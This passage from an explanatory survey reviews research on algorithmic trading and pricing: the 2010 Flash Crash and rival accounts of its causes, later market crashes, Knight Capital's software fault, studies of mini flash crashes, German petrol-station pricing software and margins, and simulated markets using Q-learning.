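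At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on the Chicago exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that the safeguard took effect when a run of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level, would have moved the price by more than six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or withdraw orders, but not trade. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 with an auction like the one that starts each day. The price steadied and soon began to rise, while the mutual fund's program went on selling until about 2:51.

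Trading in many individual shares then got worse. Trading firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved beyond certain limits, and the fall in the index had set off many of these pauses at once. Staff at each firm had to decide whether to resume trading. They worried that the prices were errors, that the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with lopsided holdings, or that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Meanwhile, firms that usually fill small investors' orders from their own holdings began sending most of those orders to the exchanges, where there were few buyers left.

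Sell orders with no price limit were then matched with stub quotes. These are offers to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000, which market makers post only to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites Accenture, a consulting company whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled all of them. But over 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

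Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the US Senate two weeks later that the Dow fell from 10,445.84 at 2:42 to 9,872.57 at 2:47. The 2:47 level was 9.16% below the previous day's close, not enough of a drop to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. Most securities were trading normally again by about 3:00, and the Dow closed 348 points down.

### Where the loop lay

Linking sales to volume is a common way to avoid disturbing a market. When many contracts are changing hands, there are usually plenty of buyers, and a seller who accounts for little of the trading is hardly noticed. The method failed on 6 May because much of the trading consisted of firms passing the same contracts to one another without wanting to keep them. In a speech quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, said that a large order needs buyers who will hold the contracts for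 more than a few seconds.

The mutual fund's program sold contracts, and high-frequency traders bought them and traded them among themselves. This raised volume, so the program sold more to keep its share at 9%. As a rough model, suppose each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading within a minute, including its own sale. The program then sells another 0.09k contracts in the next minute, so the feedback loop sustains itself if k is at least about 11. A contract that changes hands every five seconds would exceed that threshold. The true value of k is unknown because volume figures don't show which trades the program prompted.

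This loop alone does not explain why the price fell. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, about two and a half times as fast, while the price was rising. The program was still following the same rule, but by then other traders wanted to buy.

The earlier selling was so damaging because buyers disappeared, driven away by a separate feedback loop. Falling prices triggered the trading firms' pauses, each withdrawal left fewer orders in the book, and the next sale then moved the price further. Any one firm was wise to stop trading when its prices might be wrong. The regulators' staff observed that the market can cope when a single firm does this, but that a liquidity crisis can develop when many do it together. They do not trace the crash to a malfunction in any of these programs, which makes it a clear example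 of an emergent failure.

### The dispute over causes

The staff's explanation combines a nervous market, thin order books and one very large sale by a program that ignored price. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit." Within a day of the findings, the Chicago exchange objected that the staff had put too much weight on the mutual fund. The fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and its selling made up less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low.

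Those figures are a weaker defence than they appear, because so much of the volume was hot potato trading. A better comparison is with investors who meant to keep their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the buyers bought about 50,000. The mutual fund's 35,000 contracts were around two fifths of the selling. Without them, and with everything else unchanged, purchases would have slightly exceeded sales. But other trading might have changed too. Some of the other sellers may have been reacting to the fall that the program helped to cause, and the lower prices surely attracted some of the buyers.

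#### The high-frequency traders

Many people blamed the high-frequency traders for panicking. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with confidential records of the accounts on each side of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Sixteen accounts traded constantly but never built up large holdings, and the researchers classed these as high-frequency traders. They then measured how those accounts' holdings changed from second to second as the price moved, first on the three ordinary days and then during the crash.

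The high-frequency traders' pattern hardly changed while prices were falling, and only one of the many relevant coefficients differed. The slower market makers did change their behaviour. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the total never passed 6,000 even with the market makers included. So they had never been in a position to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. Someone studying them on 5 May would have seen the same behaviour that proved inadequate the next day.

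The usual behaviour was not harmless, though. On the ordinary days, these firms made about 34% of the purchases that used up waiting sell orders, but 58% of the last hundred such purchases before the price went up. They were quick to buy the last contracts at the old price before it rose, and quick to sell at the old price before it fell. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no conclusion about cause from these patterns. They had records only of completed trades, so they could not see how many orders firms had withdrawn. Their findings agree with the regulators' account but do not independently support it, because the regulators' staff relied partly on an early version of the study.

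#### One-sided trading before the crash

A different explanation starts hours earlier. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, for instance by buying from sellers who already know that bad news is on its way. Trading of this kind is called toxic. The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed measuring it by dividing the day's trading into blocks of equal volume and calculating how lopsided each block is:

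|purchases − sales| / total volume.

A purchase is a trade that the buyer started, and a sale is one that the seller started. A block of 1,000 contracts with 300 purchases and 700 sales scores 0.4, and the measure is the average score over recent blocks. In a 2011 paper, the three economists reported that the measure was abnormally high in the hours before the crash, and argued that market makers had left because trading had become too toxic.

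If that is right, the measure could have served as a warning. But Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found that its level one hour before the crash on 6 May was not unusual. It had been higher on 71 earlier days in their sample (12%), or on 189 days (31%) in another version of the calculation. An alarm set at that level would have given many false warnings. One-sided trading may still have helped to drive market makers away.

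#### A single trade, or a break between markets

Eric Hunsader, head of the market-data company Nanex, told Euromoney that the mutual fund was a red herring. In Hunsader's account, another trader bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, which cleared all ten visible levels of buy orders. The prices of hundreds of related securities then had to change at once, and the resulting data overwhelmed the systems that process it. Nanex also said that the fund's program never sold to waiting buyers and only posted offers for others to accept. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had access to the fund's trading data, found that only half its orders could wait in the book. The other half were market orders, which trade immediately with waiting buyers.

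Aldrich and colleagues give some evidence against the idea that data traffic caused the crash. On 9 August 2011, at a time of similar stress, the Chicago exchange handled more messages than on any previous day, and E-mini prices moved much as they had on 6 May, but without the crash. However, their comparison covers messages about futures, while Hunsader's theory is mostly about the systems that carried share prices.

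In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the crash became so deep because arbitrage broke down. While arbitrageurs are active, someone selling E-minis in Chicago can in effect reach every buyer of American shares, but without them the seller can reach only the buyers in Chicago. Menkveld and Yueshen date the breakdown to about 2:44:27, a minute before the low. They write in INSEAD Knowledge that the shares in which arbitrage failed first were the first to crash. They describe their evidence as suggestive. An outside cause, such as a general withdrawal by trading firms, could have produced the same order of events.

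Aldrich and colleagues suggest that arbitrage may have stopped because arbitrageurs reached the position limits they had agreed with the firms guaranteeing their trades. Each purchase of E-minis against a sale of shares was profitable on paper, but arbitrageurs had no chance to unwind these trades while the market only fell, so their positions grew. If so, limits meant to protect each arbitrageur stopped the arbitrage that normally steadies prices.

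#### The case against Navinder Sarao

The CFTC (2015) accused the London trader Navinder Sarao of helping to create the conditions for the crash through spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Fortune (2015) reported that US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash. Prosecutors said Sarao's program typically placed 600 sell orders at each of the fourth to seventh price levels above the market. Orders that far from the market could suggest that heavy selling was coming, with little risk that anyone would buy the 2,400 contracts.

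Aldrich and colleagues estimated how such orders affect prices by comparing the balance of buy and sell orders in each five-second interval with the price change in the next, over 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011. An extra 2,400 sell orders at those four levels was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent). The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the crash, some 37,000 times as much. When the researchers excluded 6 May, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A more elaborate model, which let trades, orders and prices affect each other over two minutes, also gave effects of a few hundredths of a basis point at most.

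In the half hour before the crash, the sell side of the order book was unusually full at the distance from the best price where Sarao was placing orders. But it had been similarly full on several days in late April and early May, and the market did not crash on those days.

In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million (CFTC, 2016). According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on several days, including 6 May. This establishes that his orders were illegal, but not that the market would not have crashed without them.

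The estimates of Aldrich and colleagues do not entirely clear Sarao either. They are averages over 34 mostly ordinary days, so they may understate the effect of the same orders when a market is close to breaking down. The researchers also accept that nobody can now rule out that some firms' programs monitored the distant levels of the order book and left the market because of the orders there. They conclude that Sarao's trading was probably not a necessary cause of the crash, and that nobody could have foreseen such a result from it.

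#### How the explanations compare

| Account | Main cause proposed | Data used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC and SEC staff | A large automated sale into a thin market | Trading records, interviews with firms | Prices rose while the same program sold faster |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | More selling than short-term traders would ever hold | Every E-mini trade over four days, by account | No record of withdrawn orders |
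| Easley and colleagues | Toxic trading that drove out market makers | Volumes of buying and selling | Similar readings on many calm days |
| Nanex | One rapid sale of 3,000 contracts | Market-data feeds | Trader never identified |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | Failure of arbitrage between markets | The fund's own trades, order book every 25 milliseconds | Order of events fits other causes too |
| CFTC case against Sarao | Deceptive sell orders | Sarao's orders, statistical estimates | Similar imbalances on days without a crash |

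Aldrich and colleagues agree with the regulators' staff. They had the complete E-mini order book to the millisecond, but not the traders' names. They also ran a simulation with two high-frequency traders and one participant who represents everybody else. In it, the risk of a crash depends on how much of the trading comes from high-frequency traders who use up orders and how much from people with a longer view. Once the people with a longer view have left, a price can collapse without any news.

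Reconstructions of the crash agree on much of the story. The market was already under strain, with far fewer buy orders than in the morning. The steep fall began in E-minis and reached shares through traders who deal in both. No economic or company news explains a 5% fall and recovery within half an hour. Trading volume was a poor guide to liquidity, and the penny prices came from stub quotes. The reconstructions disagree mostly about which of several contributing causes were necessary for the crash.

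Researchers also disagree about what ended the crash. The regulators' staff credit the five-second pause with giving buyers time to return, and E-mini prices did start to rise immediately afterwards. But Aldrich and colleagues found that orders for SPY in New Jersey, which had responded to price changes in Chicago within about eight milliseconds before the pause, did not respond at all for about eight minutes after it. The two prices drifted apart by the equivalent of five index points or more. They also found that reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later since the crash began. The recovery started just after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the system began marking those reports as late. Traders may have come back because they could finally tell old prices from new ones, though Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary. The regulators' staff did not consider data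 delays a primary cause of the crash.

### Later crashes in other markets

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, once the agency and the White House had denied the story. The sellers included both people and programs that read headlines. They had all received the same false signal at the same time, so the crash needed no feedback loop to start. Ross and colleagues produced something similar when they gave all their simulated traders the same misleading commentary.

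The market for US government bonds, one of the most liquid in the world, had a flash crash in reverse on 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rose back, so their price shot up and came down again. Five US agencies investigated and published a joint report in 2015. They found no single cause, and nothing like the 75,000-contract sale of 2010. Firms had reduced the size of their standing orders beforehand, just as trading volume was surging. The market recovered without a pause in trading. Kirilenko and colleagues saw the episode as a sign that the crash of 2010 might not be a one-off.

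In October 2025 crypto prices fell in a feedback loop created by the exchanges' rules. Many crypto traders borrow heavily. A trader who puts down $1,000 to hold $10,000 of Bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange's software automatically sells the holding shortly before that point. The sale pushes the price down, which triggers more automatic sales. On 10 October President Trump threatened new 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and prices began to slide. Within a day exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money, according to the data company CoinGlass.

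Prices also diverged between crypto exchanges, much as Menkveld and Yueshen describe for 2010. USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Unlike in 2010, there was real news behind the fall, and Bitcoin recovered only part of its losses in the following hours. It is hard to tell how much of the drop was a reasonable response to the tariffs and how much came from forced selling.

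Fixed rules and simple programs can explain all of these events. No regulator, exchange or major news organisation appears to have confirmed the "Agent Flash Crash" of March 2026 or the "February Wick", both of which vendors' blogs attribute to AI agents.

### Knight Capital, a crash with one cause

Knight Capital, one of the largest market makers in American shares, nearly collapsed on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its own systems, with no contribution from other firms' programs. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had been installing new trading software on eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old, abandoned function, and the eighth server still had that function. It broke a customer's order into small ones and sent them out until the order was complete. But Knight had since moved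 the code that counted completed trades, so the function never stopped sending orders.

That morning the server received 212 customer orders and turned them into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the trading and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

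Testing that one server would have exposed the fault, as would comparing the number of shares bought with the number customers had ordered. Neither check would have helped in 2010, because the mutual fund's program sold exactly as many contracts as the fund had told it to. Investigators could also find out why Knight failed by reading its code, without working out how thousands of other traders had reacted.

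### What investigators can learn from a reconstruction

Accurate records of who traded when can rule out an explanation. Soon after the 2010 crash, a rumour spread that a mistyped order for shares in Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, had caused it. The records disproved this by showing that E-minis had fallen sharply before Procter & Gamble did. Records can also reveal a mechanism that the people involved could not see. During the crash, traders saw heavy volume, but only data on individual accounts showed that the same firms were passing the same contracts back and forth.

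It is much harder to say what would have happened if one thing had been different. Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can rerun the day, and that researchers don't have the code of the programs that were trading. The closest comparison is the mutual fund's earlier sale, which the market absorbed, but that sale was much slower than the one on 6 May and took place in calmer conditions. One crash and one comparison aren't enough to tell which difference mattered more. Aldrich and colleagues also raise the possibility that the market had become so unstable that any of millions of orders could have triggered the crash. In that case, removing the mutual fund's sale might only have delayed the crash until another order set it off.

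Reconstructions are even less useful for estimating how often such crashes happen, because investigators choose days when something went wrong. In the year before 6 May, two other sales at least as large as the mutual fund's took place without a crash, and the order book was just as lopsided on several calm days that April and May. We know about these days only because investigators were studying the crash. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to count all the days when markets were thin and sellers were in a hurry but prices held.

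## Statistical studies of algorithms in working markets

Large-scale studies of how algorithms affect markets have mostly used two sets of records, one of very fast price jumps on American stock exchanges and one of petrol prices in Germany. Both cover millions of prices but rarely show which ones a program set.

### Price jumps faster than a human reaction

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme moves that were too fast for people to follow. They counted a crash whenever a share's price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 events, a dozen or more per trading day, and spikes were about as common as crashes. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten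 times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

The researchers claim that markets behave differently on timescales too short for people to react. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a danger and act. Jumps that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size of a jump always makes it rarer by the same factor. Slower price movements also follow this pattern. The pattern broke down once the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds.

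Their explanation is that the programs' behaviour is correlated. A program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple, so it can use only a few recent price movements. In their model, agents that use the last m movements have 2^(m+1) possible strategies. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, so a thousand programs average about 60 per strategy. Programs with the same strategy buy and sell together. If each order counts as one unit, the model's formula gives a typical swing of 144 to 204 units, compared with about 32 if they acted independently. In a 2013 press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots*, Johnson called such crowds of programs "cyber mobs".

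The model reproduces sudden jumps and recoveries, but the price records do not show who was trading. Johnson and colleagues accept that they might need data on traders' identities to rule out other explanations. The statistical test is also less decisive than it looks, because relatively few jumps in the sample lasted more than a second, and departures from a power law are harder to detect in a small sample.

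### One large order or many programs

In trading records, one large sell order can appear as a string of trades at falling prices. Ten price drops within a few milliseconds could therefore come from ten programs reacting to each other or from one seller's large order.

In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blame these crashes on the rules for routing orders between exchanges. American rules require traders to respect better prices on other exchanges, but protect only the best price on each. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $10.00. Exchange B also has buyers for 1,000 shares at $9.99, while A has buyers for only 100 shares each at $9.95, $9.90 and $9.85. A trader with 500 shares to sell can send 100 to B, which satisfies the rule, and 400 to A. The price on A falls by 1.5%, although buyers on B would have paid $9.99 for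 the 300 shares that sold below $10.00.

Traders can send intermarket sweep orders, which an exchange carries out immediately without checking prices elsewhere. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 price jumps from four turbulent months, using the same definition as Johnson's team. The average jump was 2.45% and consisted of 19 trades in about 0.4 seconds. Sweep orders started 67.85% of the jumps. In another 4.64%, an exchange sent part of an order elsewhere and filled the rest from its own thin order book. The remaining 27.51% fitted neither pattern.

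Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty rule about crashes could not fully explain these events, because spikes were just as common. This objection does not apply to the routing rule, which affects buyers and sellers alike. Golub and colleagues suspect that high-frequency traders sent many of the sweep orders, because ordinary investors have no access to them. But their data do not identify traders, and a run of sweep orders could come from more than one firm.

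Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested the role of single orders more directly. They found 5,529 jumps in the shares of large American companies in 2007 and 2008, and measured the largest single step in the best available price during each. One step moved the price by at least 0.5% in 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, and by enough to meet the 0.8% threshold in 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes. Braun and colleagues attribute these steps to large orders, which a human trader could have placed. However, a step can also occur when somebody withdraws an order, and their data recorded times only to the nearest second.

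Thin order books explain why some shares jumped more than others. Goldman Sachs, whose order book had many empty price levels, had 124 jumps in 2008, while Apple, whose book was densely filled, had nine. Johnson and colleagues found it intriguing that the ten shares with the most jumps all belonged to financial institutions, and thin order books offer a simpler explanation for this.

Some prices recovered too quickly for the jump to have reflected a change in what investors thought the company was worth. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the jumps had almost entirely reversed after a single trade. But in about 30% of cases, less than a fifth of the jump had reversed even after many more trades.

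In *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr repeated the analysis with far more precise data for 100 heavily traded shares in each of two later years. They found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 jumps, 444 were in American Airlines shares on a single day, when investors who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. Across all the years studied, between 40% and 62% of jumps contained a single price step of more than 0.5%. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before a jump began, and the largest steps tended to occur when little was being traded. Many jumps came just after the main session opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4:00 p.m., when order books are often thin. It was usually clear within 50 to 100 trades whether a price would recover.

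Henrichs and colleagues conclude that interactions between algorithms do not appear to be responsible, because the same patterns occurred in years with different mixes of human and automated traders. This conclusion goes further than their evidence allows. They think cancelled orders leave gaps in the order book, but programs often cancel orders in response to other programs. They also had neither traders' identities nor the full order book, and they do not exclude other mechanisms.

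A single order in a thin order book is therefore enough to explain a large share of these jumps, without any interaction between algorithms. Interaction may still have thinned the book beforehand or made these jumps larger, and it may explain many of the jumps that had no dominant order.

### What fast traders do during a jump

Regulators can see which firms are trading. *How do participants behave during Flash events?* (Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues, 2018) used order records from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to study 40 jumps in British shares between January 2014 and June 2015. These were slower and broader than Johnson's events. Each price moved by at least 1% and reversed at least half of the change within thirty minutes, and each jump affected at least two trading venues. The researchers excluded jumps that followed news, so their sample concentrates on cases where interaction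 is a plausible cause.

Large investment banks did most of the trading that drove prices up or down. High-frequency traders at first traded against the movement, but later tended to join it. They also moved their waiting orders further from the current price, and in jumps shorter than a second they cancelled their best offers until the pressure eased. The banks cancelled some orders too, and buyers or sellers used up the remaining ones faster than anyone replaced them. The data did not show which orders came from the banks' own programs and which they handled for clients, so the original cause is uncertain.

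American studies also suggest that high-frequency traders rarely start a price jump. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that these traders usually absorbed other traders' orders when one share jumped, but added to the pressure when several jumped together. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders triggered extreme jumps, but found that they made the jumps worse. They warn that results depend heavily on how researchers define a jump.

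Price jumps in many shares at once are the most likely to involve interaction. In *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, Turiel and Aste (2022) looked for one-minute jumps in 300 Nasdaq shares from 2017 to 2020. Jumps that affected only a few shares mostly involved shares that were hard to trade, while heavily traded shares such as Apple and Microsoft were prominent in jumps that affected more than about five. Turiel and Aste suggest that firms trading in many shares withdrew from all of them at once, as some had in the 2010 flash crash, but did not test this.

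### High-frequency trading on ordinary days

Computerised trading usually makes markets cheaper to use by narrowing the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. If the spread is 0.1%, an investor who buys $10,000 of shares and immediately sells them loses about $10. Halving the spread would save about $5.

Golub and colleagues summarise several studies of these benefits. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automatic price updates in 2003. The switch made algorithmic trading easier, so the researchers could compare shares before and after a change that traders had not chosen. Algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made prices more informative, especially for large companies. A study of thirty large German shares found that algorithms tended to offer trades when spreads were wide and take them when spreads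 were narrow, and found no evidence that they made prices more volatile.

In a study of 120 Nasdaq shares, Jonathan Brogaard found that high-frequency traders often offered the best price and reduced volatility, but added only a quarter as much depth to the order book as other traders. Small investors gain from the better price, but someone with a large order may find few more shares on offer near that price.

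Averages over months of trading can also hide events that last less than two seconds. Golub and colleagues therefore compared the minute before each jump with the minute after it. The average spread across exchanges rose from 0.24% to 0.58% and was still wide a minute after the jump. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* describes a trade-off between better markets in normal times and harm in a crash, when high-frequency traders, even those an exchange pays to supply offers, take up scarce offers. None of these studies measures the everyday savings and the occasional losses on the same scale, so they do not establish the size of the net benefit.

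### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Algorithms can also cause harm by keeping prices high and stable. Germany is a good place to look for this because every petrol station there has had to report its price changes to a public authority in real time since August 2013. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these reports from January 2016 to December 2018 to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

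No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from the stations' pricing. For each station, they found the week of the sharpest change in three measures: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. Because a single sharp change could have many causes, they classed a station as an adopter only if two of the three fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

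Stations that adopted the software might have raised their margins (retail price minus wholesale price) anyway, for instance because their managers were more ambitious. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can encourage adoption by subsidising software or training staff, but it is unlikely to base a national decision on one station's manager. As a check, the researchers made similar estimates using local broadband quality, because the software needs broadband.

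On average, adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%. The effect depended on competition:

| Stations in the postcode area | Which stations adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No significant change |
| Two | Only one | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% |

On a 50-litre tank, 3.2 cents a litre comes to €1.60. At stations without rivals, the highest prices fell. If the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better, those stations should have benefited too. Postcodes are an imperfect guide to competition, though, since a station's nearest rival may be just across the boundary.

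The estimated effect varied between versions of the study. In Assad's 2020 working paper, the increase for two adopting stations was 28%. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise a later version in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. That version replaced the size of price changes with two other signs of adoption, responses to crude oil prices and to local weather, and classed only about 20% of stations as adopters. Its estimate of the average increase in margins was about 15%, and almost 40% in areas with two or three stations that had all adopted.

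### Why margins took a year to rise

In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Better forecasts or quicker reactions to wholesale costs should have raised margins as soon as the software was running. But a program that learns by trial and error may need a long time to find that cutting prices does not raise profits, and simulated pricing programs have taken a long time to settle on high prices.

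Whether a price cut is profitable depends on how quickly rivals match it. Suppose two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €50 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 750 litres an hour, so it earns €60. When the rival matches the cut, both return to 500 litres and earn €40. The first station gains €120 if the rival takes twelve hours to respond, but less than €1 if the rival takes five minutes. After that, it earns €10 an hour less than before the cut for as long as the lower price lasts.

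The stations' behaviour fits this account. Where both stations had adopted algorithms, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. These changes appeared at about the same time as the higher margins. Part of this result follows from the method, because the researchers identified adopters by their fast responses to rivals. But that does not explain why the stations became more likely to match cuts immediately and not increases.

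The delay could also have other causes. Managers may have tested the software for months before letting it set prices without approval, or vendors may have changed it later. Because so many stations adopted the software in mid-2017, the increase would often have come around mid-2018, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a year of learning from that of some other change that year. The researchers controlled for changes that affected all stations equally, but a change that mattered only where two adopters competed could still have biased their results.

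Programs can also arrive at high prices by mistake. If two of them happen to test higher prices at the same time, each loses few customers and may underestimate how much drivers care about price. Assad and colleagues cite this possibility, which the economists Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai had described. The programs' behaviour would be correlated and the effect could take time to develop, but neither program would be keeping its price high to avoid a response from the other.

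### Pricing studies from 2025 and 2026

Fast pricing software might raise prices even if only one company uses it. Alexander MacKay, an economist at the University of Virginia, calls this algorithmic coercion, according to WTOP's *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more* (2026). If one shop's program reacts immediately to rivals' prices, the rivals have little reason to compete on price, so prices could rise without any program learning to avoid price competition. This explanation may apply to online shops, but it does not fit the German results well, because margins did not change when only one of two stations had adopted the software.

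Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao's study of Amazon found that pricing algorithms can lower prices. It used data from nearly 2,400 product searches, repeated many times, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher*. Prices fell in categories where algorithms were common and shoppers compared few products. PYMNTS's *AI Pricing Isn’t the Enemy Consumers Think It Is* reports that the data covered more than two million products and attributes the effect to advertising. Sellers bid for prominent places in search results and build the cost into their prices. Berman and Zhao argue that algorithms can learn to bid less against each other, which lowers sellers' costs and lets them charge less.

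People may also undo what algorithms learn. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to use pricing algorithms that kept prices high when competing with each other. Participants who could override the algorithms often did, and some undercut the prices that other participants' algorithms had set. Participants used the algorithms less as they gained experience, and the study found only limited evidence that the algorithms encouraged collusion. German petrol stations may be different, because software vendors said, in promotional material that Clark and Ershov's team read, that most customers let the programs run without human intervention.

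### Limits of the market evidence

Better labels would settle some of these disputes. Braun and colleagues note that the German exchange Xetra introduced a marker for automated orders, but that American markets had no equivalent. In the petrol study, using different signs of adoption reduced the share of stations classed as adopters from about 30% to 20%, so many stations are hard to classify. Random misclassification usually makes an effect look smaller. For example, if a quarter of the pairs classed as adopters had not adopted, a true increase of 40% would appear as 30%. But a station could also be wrongly classed as an adopter because a new manager started changing prices more often, and any increase in margins would then be due to the manager.

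Companies also choose when to use algorithms, so whatever led them to adopt one may itself have changed their prices. Using the brand's decision to adopt the software, instead of each station's, reduces this problem at petrol stations but does not remove it, since a brand might adopt the software as part of a wider plan to raise margins. High-frequency traders likewise choose when to trade, and they may be more active in shares that were already becoming volatile.

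Even if the software raised margins, that would not prove that the programs coordinated. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company in their study. They also could not see whether rival stations used the same software. A shared vendor could coordinate prices by combining its customers' data, as tenants alleged in more than twenty American lawsuits against the rental-software company RealPage in 2022 and 2023. Two independent programs might instead learn, by reacting to each other's prices, not to undercut each other. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators survey which stations use which software, and test suspect programs in simulated markets to see whether they punish a rival's price cuts.

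## Simulated markets with learning and language-model traders

In a simulated market, researchers choose which programs take part, record every decision and can run the same market a thousand times with one feature changed. Researchers who study real petrol prices, by contrast, have to guess which stations use pricing software. Goldstein (2026), an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave two more reasons for using simulations in a presentation to a European Central Bank forum. When several programs learn from one another, the mathematics is usually too hard to solve, and real trading data are too limited to study the programs directly.

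### Fixed rules and flash crashes

The simplest artificial markets contain only traders with fixed rules. *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) describes one with slow and fast traders. Slow traders place orders at regular intervals. Some buy when the price is below the share's true value, others when it has just risen, and they tend to switch to whichever rule has been more profitable. Fast traders trade only when the price moves by more than a set threshold. They then choose at random whether to buy or sell, and size their orders to what is available on the other side of the order book.

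The researchers counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5% and recovered within thirty trading sessions, each representing a minute. They ran the market fifty times, for 1,200 sessions each. With both kinds of trader present, there were 8.8 flash crashes per run on average. With only slow traders, there were none, and prices were a quarter as volatile.

A large price change brings many fast traders into the market in the same session. When most of them happen to sell, they use up the waiting buy orders and the price drops. When fast traders cancelled unfilled orders sooner, crashes became more frequent but shorter, because fewer old orders were left to slow the recovery.

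At 8.8 crashes in 1,200 minutes, an American trading day of six and a half hours would have about three. Falls of 5% are far rarer in real markets, so the model shows that these rules are enough to cause crashes but is little guide to how often to expect them. Its fast traders also differ from the slow ones in their thresholds and in how they size orders, so removing them can't show that speed alone causes the crashes.

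### How a program learns to keep prices high

Most simulated pricing programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). The program keeps a table with a number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and action a. This number estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. After each round the program updates the number for the action it took:

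new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ profit + ρ × best Q(s′) ].

Here s′ is the new situation, and best Q(s′) is the highest number in the table for that situation. ρ is the weight on future profit, and α sets how strongly each new experience overrides earlier ones. The program usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes tries another at random. Most experiments reduce this exploration over time.

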